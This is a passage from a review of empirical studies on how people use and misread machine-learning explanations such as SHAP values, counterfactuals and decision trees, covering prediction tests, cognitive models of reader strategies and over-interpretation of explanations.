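| Calculating backwards | 57.0% | 47.3% | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Moving a feature by sign and size | 55.8% | 50.3% | 71.4% | 44.9% |
| Crossing a tree cutoff | 61.3% | 33.2% | 69.4% | 49.0% |
| Repeating an earlier change | 31.4% | 20.9% | 43.0% | 32.7% |

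Crossing a cutoff on the wine tree usually changed the tree's output, but it changed the network's output only a third of the time. Although the tree agreed with the network on 90% of the original cases, it was a poor guide to where the network's output would change. Someone who understood the tree and made the smallest change possible, as instructed, would often fail. Larger changes worked better in the simulation, but real participants with the tree made more cautious changes than those with weights, which probably made them succeed less often.

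The simulation does less to explain why one way of using weights beat another. With the weights in view, simulated readers who calculated got 64.6% of mushrooms and 48.6% of wines right, while those who judged by sign and size got 49.4% and 75.5%. Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental arithmetic harder. That may well be true of people, but CoXAM does not model this difficulty. The value of e stays the same if every contribution is ten times larger, and a calculation takes two seconds whatever the numbers are.

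### Ignoring the explanation

People do not always use the explanation they are given. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave 156 participants ten practice cases with correct answers, then asked them to write down their strategy. The cases were imaginary alien patients, and the explanation was a list from an "alien researcher" showing how much each measurement mattered and in which direction. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether the alien was healthy, predicted how a risk score would respond to a change, or judged whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement.

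Fifteen participants described multiplying the measurements by the weights and adding up the results. Nine ignored the explanation and went by the highest or lowest measurements. One of them wrote, "Looking at the highest number in measurement." This shortcut ignores the weights, so it may have nothing to do with the model's rule. Sixteen made up rules from the practice cases, such as requiring a low glow whenever the core temperature was 40 or above. Eleven settled on an ideal range for some measurements. Four used the explanation but misread the weights as target values and checked whether the measurements matched them.

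One researcher coded all these answers, and some people may appear under more than one description. The published descriptions cover at most two thirds of the participants, so they are better evidence of the variety of strategies than of how common each one is.

Ignoring the explanation sometimes worked. In the risk-score task, some participants saw the same explanation for every case. Several of them ignored it, used the practice cases to work out which measurements raised or lowered the score, and did well. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an unchanging explanation was easier to ignore, which left people free to study the measurements. They had also deliberately given some participants explanations poorly suited to the task, so ignoring the explanation could be good judgment in those groups.

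In *CoAX*, a companion to the CoXAM study, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 20 students think aloud while using two kinds of local explanation. One showed how important each feature was for the output, and the other also showed which way each feature pushed the output. When directions were shown, all the students roughly added up the contributions, sometimes just by counting bars. Without directions, some students guessed them from earlier cases, and others looked for a remembered case that was similar on the most important features. A few ignored the feature values and looked for patterns in the importance scores, such as the output being Type 1 whenever vinegar taint scored higher than alcohol. One student stopped using the scores because predictions based on them were "sometimes" wrong.

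In the online part of the CoAX study, which had 335 participants, Rawshan and colleagues estimate that people ignored the importance scores in 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. Accuracy was generally lowest in these sessions. The students' remarks suggest that some people tried to use the scores before ignoring them.

When people are given no explanation, many look for a single feature that accounts for the outputs. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 rules, let them practice with feedback, and asked how they thought the ranking worked. About half (52%) named one feature, and it was often a familiar one, such as likes, that the rule did not use.

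A wrong feature can predict well when it is correlated with the right one, as with income and years in the job. Two participants predicted almost perfectly by ranking posts of a certain age lower, so they had no reason to change their minds, although the actual rule counted first-person pronouns. More than 50 participants described adding features after practice questions contradicted their first idea. People who named several features rarely said how they combined. A belief that the ranking has "something to do with views, retweets, date posted" is hard to disprove, because some combination of those features would fit almost any order.

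### Mistake or sensible economy?

A reader can leave out features without changing the answer if their combined size is smaller than the total from the features kept. With +4, +3 and −0.5, the +4 alone is enough, because the other two could subtract at most 3.5 even if both were negative. With +4, −3 and −1.5, it isn't enough, because the other two subtract 4.5. It is sensible to save effort by glancing at the remaining features and stopping only when they look small. Always following the largest feature is a mistake, even though it often gives the right answer.

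Whether readers can safely skip small contributions also depends on what they want to know. Small contributions rarely matter for predicting a loan decision, but someone who skips them when checking the bank's model for forbidden features would miss any that contribute only a little.

Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM on computational rationality, a theory that treats departures from ideal reasoning as adaptive trade-offs between accuracy and effort rather than as errors. In one comparison, simulated readers who saw both kinds of explanation for wine preferred tracing the tree to judging by sign and size. Tracing the tree was slightly less accurate but took about 9 seconds instead of 11. This illustrates how such a trade-off could work, but it can't show that people's shortcuts are sensible, because the simulation assumes that people choose strategies by weighing accuracy against time.

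Repeating an earlier change had the lowest success rate of any strategy, yet CoXAM attributes about 43% of the slider trials with a tree to it. Participants received £7 for a session that lasted 51 minutes on average and got no feedback on their edits, so they had little reason to work harder and no way to discover that the repeated change was failing. Repeating it was an understandable way to save effort under those conditions, but it taught them nothing about the network. With editing access, one failed attempt would have shown them that the change didn't work.

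### What a good fit can show about thinking

The 43% is inferred from people's answers, since nobody observed which strategy the online participants used. Its reliability depends on how well CoXAM fits those answers. Rawshan and colleagues measured the fit by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a simulation gives higher probability to the answers a person chose. Tossing a coin gives 27.7 over 40 predictions. The table shows the range of averages across the two datasets and the different explanations.

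| Method of predicting people's answers | Negative log-likelihood over 40 trials |
|---|---|
| CoXAM | 18.9 to 21.5 |
| Following the tree, with occasional random answers | 21.7 to 29.7 |
| Following the weights | 26.8 to 37.0 |
| Copying the output of similar earlier cases | 24.0 to 30.1 |
| Tossing a coin | 27.7 |

CoXAM did best throughout, but several of the alternatives were no better than random guessing, so beating them is a modest achievement. Its scores amount to giving the chosen answer a probability of about 58% to 62%. Rawshan and colleagues also fitted three settings in CoXAM to each person's 40 answers, then scored it on those same answers. On their second measure, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes adjustable settings, CoXAM scored between 48.8 and 54.1. Lower is again better, and random guessing would score 55.5. For people who had the mushroom tree,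 following the tree with occasional random answers fitted better than CoXAM, at 47.1 against 52.5.

The comparison is closer still for the slider trials. CoXAM was better at predicting which feature people would move than a baseline that assumed they favored the features most important to the network. But the BIC figures for these trials include no penalty for adjustable settings, and adding one for CoXAM's three settings would put the baseline ahead in four of the six conditions. If the penalty excludes the setting that mainly affects how far people move the slider, CoXAM is narrowly ahead in all six.

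CoXAM matched group averages more closely. Across 12 conditions, its simulated accuracy in the prediction task was typically within about two percentage points of people's accuracy. However, some agreement was to be expected because the simulated readers' settings came from the same participants.

The CoAX simulation has similar problems. When signed contributions were shown, two general-purpose learning programs had better BIC scores than CoAX (21.3 and 22.3, compared with 25.7). Random guessing would score about 25.0 over the 18 answers in each session. CoAX gave higher probability to people's answers than any competing program did, but not by enough to offset BIC's penalty for its extra parameters. Random answering was the best fit for about 14% of participants, who may have been guessing or using a strategy the researchers had not included.

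Even a much better fit would show only that the proposed steps are enough to produce people's answers, because different steps could produce the same ones. For example, when three features contribute +4, +3 and −0.5, people will say Type 2 whether they add everything up, judge by sign and size, or follow the largest feature. Researchers who see only the answers are in much the same position as the applicant trying to choose between two rules that fit every loan decision. The students' remarks are independent evidence that people use these strategies, but not of how often online participants used each one.

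Unlike the applicant, researchers can choose the cases. They could distinguish between following the largest feature and adding everything up by using trials like +4, −3 and −1.5, where the two strategies give opposite answers. Response times could also help, because CoXAM predicts that tracing a tree is about two seconds faster than calculating with weights. Rawshan and colleagues used rough time estimates to model how people choose a strategy, but did not try to match people's actual response times.

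## Tests of whether people can predict the model's outputs

A prediction test usually has two phases. In the learning phase, people see cases with the model's outputs, and some people also see explanations. In the test phase, they predict the model's outputs for new cases. If the people who saw explanations predict better, researchers usually conclude that the explanations helped them understand the model.

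Correct predictions are weaker evidence that participants have learned the model's rules if they can see the explanation during the test. If a participant has to predict the bank's linear model's decision for the applicant at (35, 3) with that applicant's SHAP values on the screen, they only have to see that the resulting score of 47 is below the 60 needed for approval. They would get the answer right without learning that each year in the job adds 4 points, so they wouldn't be able to work out the decision for the next applicant without an explanation.

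Researchers can avoid this by removing the explanation before the test, but then they are testing memory as well as understanding. Or they can leave less direct information in view, such as the weights of the whole model, which people still have to apply to each case. The experiments below made different choices, which explains much of their disagreement.

### Apartment prices with the weights shown or hidden

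*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants worked with a model that predicted the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, including bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. For some participants the model used only bathrooms and floor area, and for others it used all eight features. In each group, some participants saw the model's weights and the rest saw only its inputs and outputs.

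The two-feature model was simple enough to work out by hand:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The predicted price of an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet is $840,000. The researchers built the eight-feature model around the same three numbers and chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so for those apartments the groups differed only in how the model was presented to them.

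In the first experiment, 1,250 people began with ten practice apartments. Those with a model saw its prediction, estimated the price themselves and then learned the real price. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the selling price themselves. People who were shown the model's weights could see them throughout. A fifth group had no model and only estimated prices. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants. The table shows average errors on the ten ordinary test apartments.

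| Model as presented | Guessing the model's output | The same, prices divided by ten | Estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $12,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $26,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

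Seeing two weights helped people guess the model's output much more accurately, but seeing eight did not help. In both experiments, the group that saw eight weights guessed significantly worse than the other three groups taken together. Even the best group missed by $132,000 on average, though anyone who did the sum correctly would have been within $50,000 every time, because only rounding would have made their answer differ from the model's. This suggests that many people estimated roughly, as some of the wine and mushroom students did.

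In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before the model and its prediction appeared on the screen. Those who had seen the model's two weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the price of a bathroom and of a square foot from the weights.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to make better use of it. Participants whose model had two visible weights followed its predictions no more closely than those whose model had eight hidden ones. Participants with a model estimated prices better than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions, which were off by about $180,000 on average.

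### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two apartments in the test were trick cases. One was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model predicted $1,516,000, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms. There was no real price to compare this with, but the researchers were confident that it was far too high.

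In both experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment than people with hidden weights did. For the two-bathroom apartment, people with visible weights estimated the price less accurately than those with hidden weights, and people who had no model did better than either group. The researchers had expected visible weights to help people catch the model's mistakes, because the cause was on the screen.

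Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is information overload. With so many numbers on the screen, people may have overlooked how odd the apartment was. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's output still in view. Those who could work out the formula saw a figure near $1.5 million. Those who could not had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and these lower guesses may have protected them from the model's mistake.

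In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and the harm from visible weights disappeared. This fits both reasons, since participants had already looked closely at each apartment and had their own estimates to anchor on. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, distinguished between the two reasons. Participants did not have to guess the model's output, so they could not anchor on that guess. Half of them also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

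Without the warning, people who saw the weights valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who did not. With the warning, both groups' average was $1.27 million. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, there was a similar gap without the warning ($1.03 million compared with $0.92 million) and no significant gap with it.

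Anchoring on one's own guess of the model's output can't fully explain the gap, which remained when the guess was removed. The case for overload is also weaker than it looks, because the formula in the fourth experiment had only two weights and a constant. If the amount of information were the problem, people in the earlier experiments should have noticed clearly fewer mistakes with eight weights than with two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features.

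Another possible explanation is that visible weights make a bad price look justified. Someone who sees three bathrooms at $350,000 each has a reason for the total. A warning to consider the layout would weaken that reason, so it would close the gap under this explanation too. The researchers did not record what participants looked at or thought, and they note that even people who corrected the price may not have known why the model got it wrong.

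### Five explanations, from memory and side by side

Hase and Bansal ran a much smaller experiment with stricter controls. They analyzed 2,166 predictions from 29 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took part a second time, with new data and a new kind of explanation. One task used a model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a model that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000.

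Each participant received one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchor rules, Prototype, Decision Boundary, or Composite, which combined the other four. Prototype showed the known case that the model treated as most similar, with the features that mattered most to the match. Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits to the case, ending with one that changed the model's output.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted the outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited cases, once without an explanation and once with an explanation of the original case beside the edited one.

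The table shows the change in accuracy from the first round to the second, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two results columns split the answers by type of data, and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
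| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold, for LIME and Prototype, are distinguishable from zero. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, so these two are only weak evidence that LIME and Prototype work. The intervals are so wide that most of the other explanations could also have helped by eight or ten points without the experiment detecting it, so the results are almost no evidence that the others don't work.

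Two features of the design make the positive results harder to interpret. Everyone answered the same questions twice, with explanations always in the second round, so practice could account for part of any gain. The Prototype method works by building its own model, which classifies by similarity, so Prototype users and LIME users were predicting different models.

Some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples when they had to predict the model's outputs. This may be why Prototype seemed to help in the counterfactual test, where the explanation appeared next to the case, but not in the forward test. The people who had to recall a decision tree in Rawshan and colleagues' study had the same difficulty. A person may understand an explanation while reading it and still fail a forward test ten minutes later.

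People also did not always predict the output correctly with the explanation in view. One review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", counted as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a smaller negative weight to "sucks", which suggests that the output would not change. With LIME or Prototype, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

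Another positive review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". In the edited version the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the model's output changed to negative. The anchor rule for the original was the single word "bittersweet", which the edit removed, so the rule no longer applied. LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so a careful reader would have concluded that the edits could hardly affect the output. Only 7 of 13 answers were right. Because the explanations did not contain the answer, participants who answered wrongly may have read them correctly.

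### Ranges instead of single values

Most counterfactual explanations give a single new value for each feature they change, but some newer methods give a range. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds with 252 people playing rejected loan applicants. In one example, the single-value explanation gave $854 as an income at which the application would have been approved, while the range explanation gave $412 to $1,013. The range method guaranteed that the model would approve any application whose features all fell within their ranges.

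Participants answered twelve questions of three kinds. They picked the change most likely to get an application approved, predicted the decision on a new application, and named the feature of an approved application that could change least before the application was rejected. People given ranges got 9.24 of the 12 right on average, and people given single values got 5.46. Assuming that each prediction was a choice between approved and rejected, and that the last kind of question offered all four features, random guessing would have averaged about 4.3, not far below the score of people given single values.

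The explanation stayed on the screen, however, and the researchers built the answer options by changing an application to fit the explanation and then adjusting some of its values. Someone with a range could often find the answer by checking whether a number fell inside it, and 59 of the 127 people with ranges described doing this. Someone with a single value had to decide whether an income of $1,000 was close enough to $854, because the explanation didn't give the limit. Of the 125 people in that group, 45 described judging by closeness, which is unreliable because the model may reject a near application and approve a distant one. The result is strong evidence that ranges are more useful to a rejected applicant, but the test measured the information in an explanation at least as much as people's understanding of the model.

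People with ranges also rated their understanding of the system higher, averaging 18.3 out of 25 across five statements, compared with 13.5 for people with single values. When predicting decisions, they chose "very likely" over "somewhat likely" an average of 2.2 times out of 4, compared with 1.3. Understanding did not differ detectably between people shown the explanation as a table, a sentence or a picture, although people with pictures finished the questions about two minutes sooner than people with sentences.

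VanNostrand and colleagues also found that self-ratings and confidence predicted scores on the twelve questions, together accounting for about 24% of the variation. They take this as a sign that people could judge their own understanding. But they appear to have pooled both groups in this calculation, and the group with ranges was higher on every measure. That difference alone would produce a correlation, even if nobody within either group could tell how well they were doing.

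In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, ratings of the explanations did not detectably predict how accurately people predicted the model's outputs. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the income data. On the income data, the Composite method got one of the highest ratings, 5.1 out of 7, and improved accuracy by 0.3 points.

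*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment with ranges, which shows what happens when the explanation is taken away. In it, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a model that used ten features. Participants got no explanation, SHAP values, a single-value counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. The counterfactuals showed what would have lowered the model's prediction by 50,000.

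For the first 20 houses, people saw the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Those given ranges did slightly better than those given no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations. For the next 20 houses, people saw only the features and guessed both the true price and the model's prediction. The groups did not differ significantly on either guess.

Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior for understanding is stronger than their results support. In the first part, people with SHAP values or single-value counterfactuals also did slightly better than people without explanations, though not significantly, and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Participants in that part estimated the price of the house, not the model's output, so they could do well by trusting the model's prediction. In a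 later part, people with ranges chose to rely on the model more often than people without explanations, at least when all the features were visible. Ranges made no detectable difference in the second part, which was the forward simulation test. The researchers did not report self-rated understanding, so the only evidence that ranges make people feel they understand more comes from the loan experiment.

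The two experiments are compatible. Ranges helped people with questions they could answer from the ranges alone, but nobody has yet shown that studying ranges teaches people a rule they can apply later. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since predicting a price from ten features is harder than predicting approval from four.

### What a prediction score can hide

The more accurate a model is, the more of its outputs a participant can predict from common sense alone. Hase and Bansal's income model was right about 83% of the time, so a participant who always gave the true answer would have matched about 83% of its outputs in an ordinary sample of cases, but only 50% in their balanced sample.

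Balancing doesn't remove the problem entirely, because participants guess from the same features as the model and can make the same mistakes. A participant who assumes that a married executive with a degree earns more than $50,000 will agree with the model's wrong prediction about one who doesn't. This may partly explain why participants predicted 71% of the income model's outputs before they saw any explanations.

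Common sense could also explain how people who couldn't see the apartment model's weights came within about $200,000 to $240,000 of its predictions, since everyone knows that bigger apartments cost more. It could also explain why the four groups in the Dutch experiment guessed the model's predictions about equally well. By then everyone had seen 20 houses with predictions and prices, so an explanation may have added little. Common sense can't explain why seeing two weights helped, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so no group should have had more of it than another.

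Prediction tests can miss people's mistaken expectations about a model. People who couldn't see the model's weights guessed too low for the three-bathroom apartment because they found its layout strange and expected the model's output to reflect that. The ten ordinary apartments had given them no reason to doubt this expectation, and their scores on those apartments didn't reveal it. VanNostrand and colleagues anticipated the problem and included counterintuitive explanations, such as one suggesting that an applicant request a larger loan to get approved. Of their 252 participants, 69 expressed confusion about why the explanations suggested particular values, but they could still use the explanation in front of them to answer.

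A low score can understate how well people understand a model. The people who saw all eight weights of the apartment model knew which features it used and how much each one counted, yet they predicted its output worse than anyone else. If the researchers had asked which features mattered, this group would probably have done better than the people who couldn't see the weights. They struggled to combine the eight weights, or possibly to accept them. The model gave total rooms a negative weight to allow for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have thought this was a mistake.

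The same difficulty could explain why SHAP values did not help people predict Dutch house prices from ten features. It is a poor explanation for the low scores of the loan applicants with single values, because they had only four features and lacked the information they needed. Hase and Bansal's forward test raises another possible cause, forgetting, which is separate from common sense and trouble with arithmetic.

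A few well-chosen cases can separate some of these possibilities. For example, a researcher could hide the weights and ask people to predict the model's prices for two apartments that are identical except that one has a single bedroom and the other has three. The two-feature model ignores bedrooms, so someone who has learned its rule will predict the same price for both, even if they miscalculate it, while someone relying on common sense will predict a higher price for the three-bedroom apartment.

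## Tests of what people wrongly read into an explanation

A person can read every number in an explanation correctly and still draw a conclusion that does not follow. Suppose a model uses a single feature, x, and gives each person a score of −(x − 5)², and the population average is −4. Because x is the only feature, its SHAP contribution is the person's score minus that average.

| x | Score | Contribution | Change in score if x rises by 1 |
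|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9 | −5 | +5 |
| 3 | −4 | 0 | +3 |
| 5 | 0 | +4 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| 8 | −9 | −5 | −7 |

People at x = 2 and x = 8 get the same explanation, a contribution of −5, but raising x by one adds 5 points at x = 2 and subtracts 7 at x = 8. A person therefore cannot tell from a negative contribution whether to raise or lower x. A contribution of 0 also does not mean that changing x would make no difference. At x = 3 the contribution is 0, yet raising x by one adds 3 points. The contribution compares a person with the population, but someone who wants a better score needs to compare their present score with their score after a change.

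If the model is linear, a reader who knows the feature's average can work out whether raising the feature helps or hurts. A negative contribution means that raising it helps if the value is below average, because the weight is positive, and hurts if the value is above average. This reasoning can fail when the model is curved. If the average x is 5, someone at x = 6 has an above-average value and a contribution of +3, but would lose 3 points by raising x.

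Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of guessing how the output responds to a feature from the contribution assigned to it is guaranteed to beat chance. The theorem covers SHAP and any other method that meets two conditions. First, the contributions must add up to the difference between the output and the average output. Second, if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each contribution must depend only on that feature's own effect.

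The proof leaves the model unchanged near the person and alters it elsewhere. In the example, lowering the scores of people with x above 8 until the population average was −20 would change the contribution at x = 2 from −5 to +11, but raising x from 2 to 3 would still add 5 points.

This is a worst-case result, and readers may do better if most of the models they meet are simple. But even in one family of simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the sign of the contribution points the wrong way at least a quarter of the time. On neural networks trained on real data, SHAP did about as well as random guessing at showing whether to raise or lower a feature.

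An out-of-scope inference is a conclusion about the model that the explanation cannot support. For example, someone might see that a feature's contribution is negative and conclude that the feature should go up. This conclusion may happen to be true, as it is at x = 2. People do seem to make this inference. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) found that people given Shapley values tended to think they knew how to change a feature to get the result they wanted, but only counterfactuals and transparent models significantly improved their ability to do so.

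### Statements that an explanation cannot settle

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested how often people notice such limits. The 200 participants were in the UK, and most knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted whether a patient had a high risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For 101 people, the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. For the other 99, it was a decision tree that used only three of the seven measurements. The researchers chose models simple enough to inspect completely, so they knew that the explanations were faithful and that any misunderstanding came from how people read them.

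Each participant saw four explanations, each for a different patient and disease so that people could not combine them. One was a bar chart of each feature's importance to the model overall. Another was a decision surface, which is like a response curve but varies two features at once. The others were a counterfactual and the model itself, shown as an equation or a tree diagram. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to determine whether only one of the statements was true.

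| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the statement | Example of a statement it could not settle | Correct when it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | The two features shown mattered most for this patient | about 24% |
| Overall importance | 68% | Raising two named features would raise the risk | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | The two features changed mattered most for this patient | 39% |
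| The model itself | 50% | A named feature mattered most for this patient | about 27% |

The approximate figures are back-calculated from the regression that Xuan and colleagues published. Random guessing among three answers would be correct 33% of the time, so for three of the explanations, people did worse than chance at recognizing what they could not infer.

People chose "cannot infer" an average of 1.875 times in eight questions, although it was the right answer to four. The percentages in the table imply that about 1.1 of those choices were correct and about 0.8 were for statements that the explanation did settle. People therefore gave this answer to about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong. They were reluctant to use it and poor at telling when it applied.

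Some people may have answered from what they already believed about health. The statement that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk of diabetes sounds true and may well be true of the model, but a chart of overall importance doesn't show it. A person who answers wrongly here has failed to separate the explanation from their other knowledge, but may still be right about the model. The "correct" answer for the model itself is also debatable, because someone with the whole equation and the patient's measurements could choose a reference and calculate each feature's contribution.

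People were almost as confident about statements the explanation didn't settle as about those it did, averaging 67 and 72 on a scale from 0 to 100. On statements about overall importance and about the model itself, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" when the explanation didn't settle the matter were significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". Xuan and colleagues read this as overconfidence, although people who feel unsure may also be more likely to choose "cannot infer".

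The study's title refers to its finding that the two explanations people understood best were also the ones they over-interpreted most. The study used only four explanations, with one kind of unsettled statement for each, so differences between the statements could have produced this pattern. The pattern did not appear among individuals, as people who scored higher on the settled statements did not do detectably better or worse on the unsettled ones. More educated people did slightly better on both, but a technical background made no detectable difference to recognizing what was missing.

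People were also less likely to notice the limits of explanations when the model was the tree, although they understood what the explanations did establish about equally well for both models. The odds of correctly answering "cannot infer" were about 1.4 times as high for logistic regression. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a model that looks easy to understand is easier to misread, and note that people tended to treat the feature the tree tests first as the most important. That can be wrong for a particular case. For example, a tree might test first whether income is at least 20 and then whether the applicant has at least 5 years in the job. An applicant with an income of 50 and 2 years in the job would be refused because of the years, although income is at the top of the diagram. However, the difference between the models was barely statistically significant, and the statements that people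 judged were not identical for the two.

### How nine people filled the gaps

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people to see how these inferences arise. All had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. A neural network had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31, based on six features such as the on-time payment rate and the number of past loans. Alex needed 50 for a higher credit limit. Participants studied one explanation at a time for two minutes, answered four questions using only that explanation, and described how they had reached each answer.

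No explanation had enough information to answer all four questions. The table shows which questions each explanation could answer and, for the rest, how many of the nine participants made an unsupported inference.

| Question | Local feature importance | Counterfactual | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on the score? | can answer | 7 | 9 |
| Did a feature's current value help or hurt? | can answer | 4 | 6 |
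| Would raising a feature raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | can answer |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | can answer | can answer |

Participants generally read the information that the explanation supported correctly. To infer information it didn't support, they relied on assumptions about how the explanation worked. One participant saw three negative contributions and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them", which would be right only if a higher value of each feature raised the score.

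Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, since changing them was enough to change the result. That inference would be wrong for the applicant at (35, 3) in the bank's linear model. A method that minimized the numerical change would suggest 3.25 more years in the job, although income made the larger negative contribution (−8.75, compared with −7).

All nine used the steepness or shape of the response curves to rank features. With the score −(x − 5)², this method would fail at x = 5, where the curve is flat but the contribution is +4, the highest possible, and at x = 3, where the curve is steep but the contribution is 0. All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants.

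These counts may overstate the confusion. A person asked for the features with the biggest impact may reasonably take this to mean the features that could change the score most, and response curves do provide evidence about that. Asking a question also suggests it has an answer, which may have discouraged people from saying they could not tell.

The counts may include some unsupported readings as supported. Participants added up the effects of several response curves to find a way for Alex to reach 50, and Xuan and colleagues treat this as a supported reading, but adding effects works only if the features do not interact. If the bank required both an income of at least 40 and at least 5 years in the job, both curves would be flat for the applicant at (35, 3). Adding them up would suggest that nothing could help, although raising both features together would get the loan approved.

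Xuan and colleagues call explanations that invite such inferences "leaky", after the software term "leaky abstraction". An explanation hides most of the details of how it was computed. Readers who only want the information shown can usually ignore those details. But readers with a different question need those details to tell whether the explanation can answer it, and they often guess the details without noticing. So whether a response curve is leaky depends on the question the reader brings to it.

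People can read other unsupported assumptions into a counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an applicant whose bank advises raising an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to do it in two years by earning and saving more. Her plan assumes that the model would still approve her with a higher income, when she is two years older, and if she ends up with more than $14,000. The counterfactual guarantees none of this, because it describes only one set of values at which the output is different. The paper did not test whether people make these assumptions, but one of the nine interviewees assumed that the effect of a suggested change would continue if the feature moved further.

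### Why a dashboard and a chatbot did not help

One remedy is to supply the missing information. In 2023, Xuan and colleagues suggested pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, and *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) developed the idea. Interview participants tried this approach after the first round, when they saw all three explanations on one dashboard. Together, the explanations contained enough information to answer all four questions.

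Most participants did not match each question to the right chart. They tended to settle on one explanation that made sense to them and use the others to confirm it. One participant had ranked the features from the response curves and took the importance chart as proof that this method worked. But two charts can agree about one applicant even if only one of them can validly answer the question. Another participant thought the number of loans had helped the applicant, Alex, because Alex was at the peak of the response curve for that feature. They felt more certain because the counterfactual left the number of loans unchanged. A third could not understand the importance chart, so they ignored it and kept using the curves.

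Next, participants questioned a chatbot that picked a suitable explanation for each question. It showed them the right chart but did not tell them that the chart they had been using could not answer the question, so it gave them no reason to doubt how they had answered it before. One person read about local feature importance and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another preferred to keep ranking features from response curves, because the curves also showed what would happen after a change.

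The interviews had nine participants and no comparison group, so they can't show how often dashboards or chatbots fail. Participants had also defended their answers aloud just before seeing the dashboard, which may have made them less willing to change their minds.

### A chatbot that explains the limits

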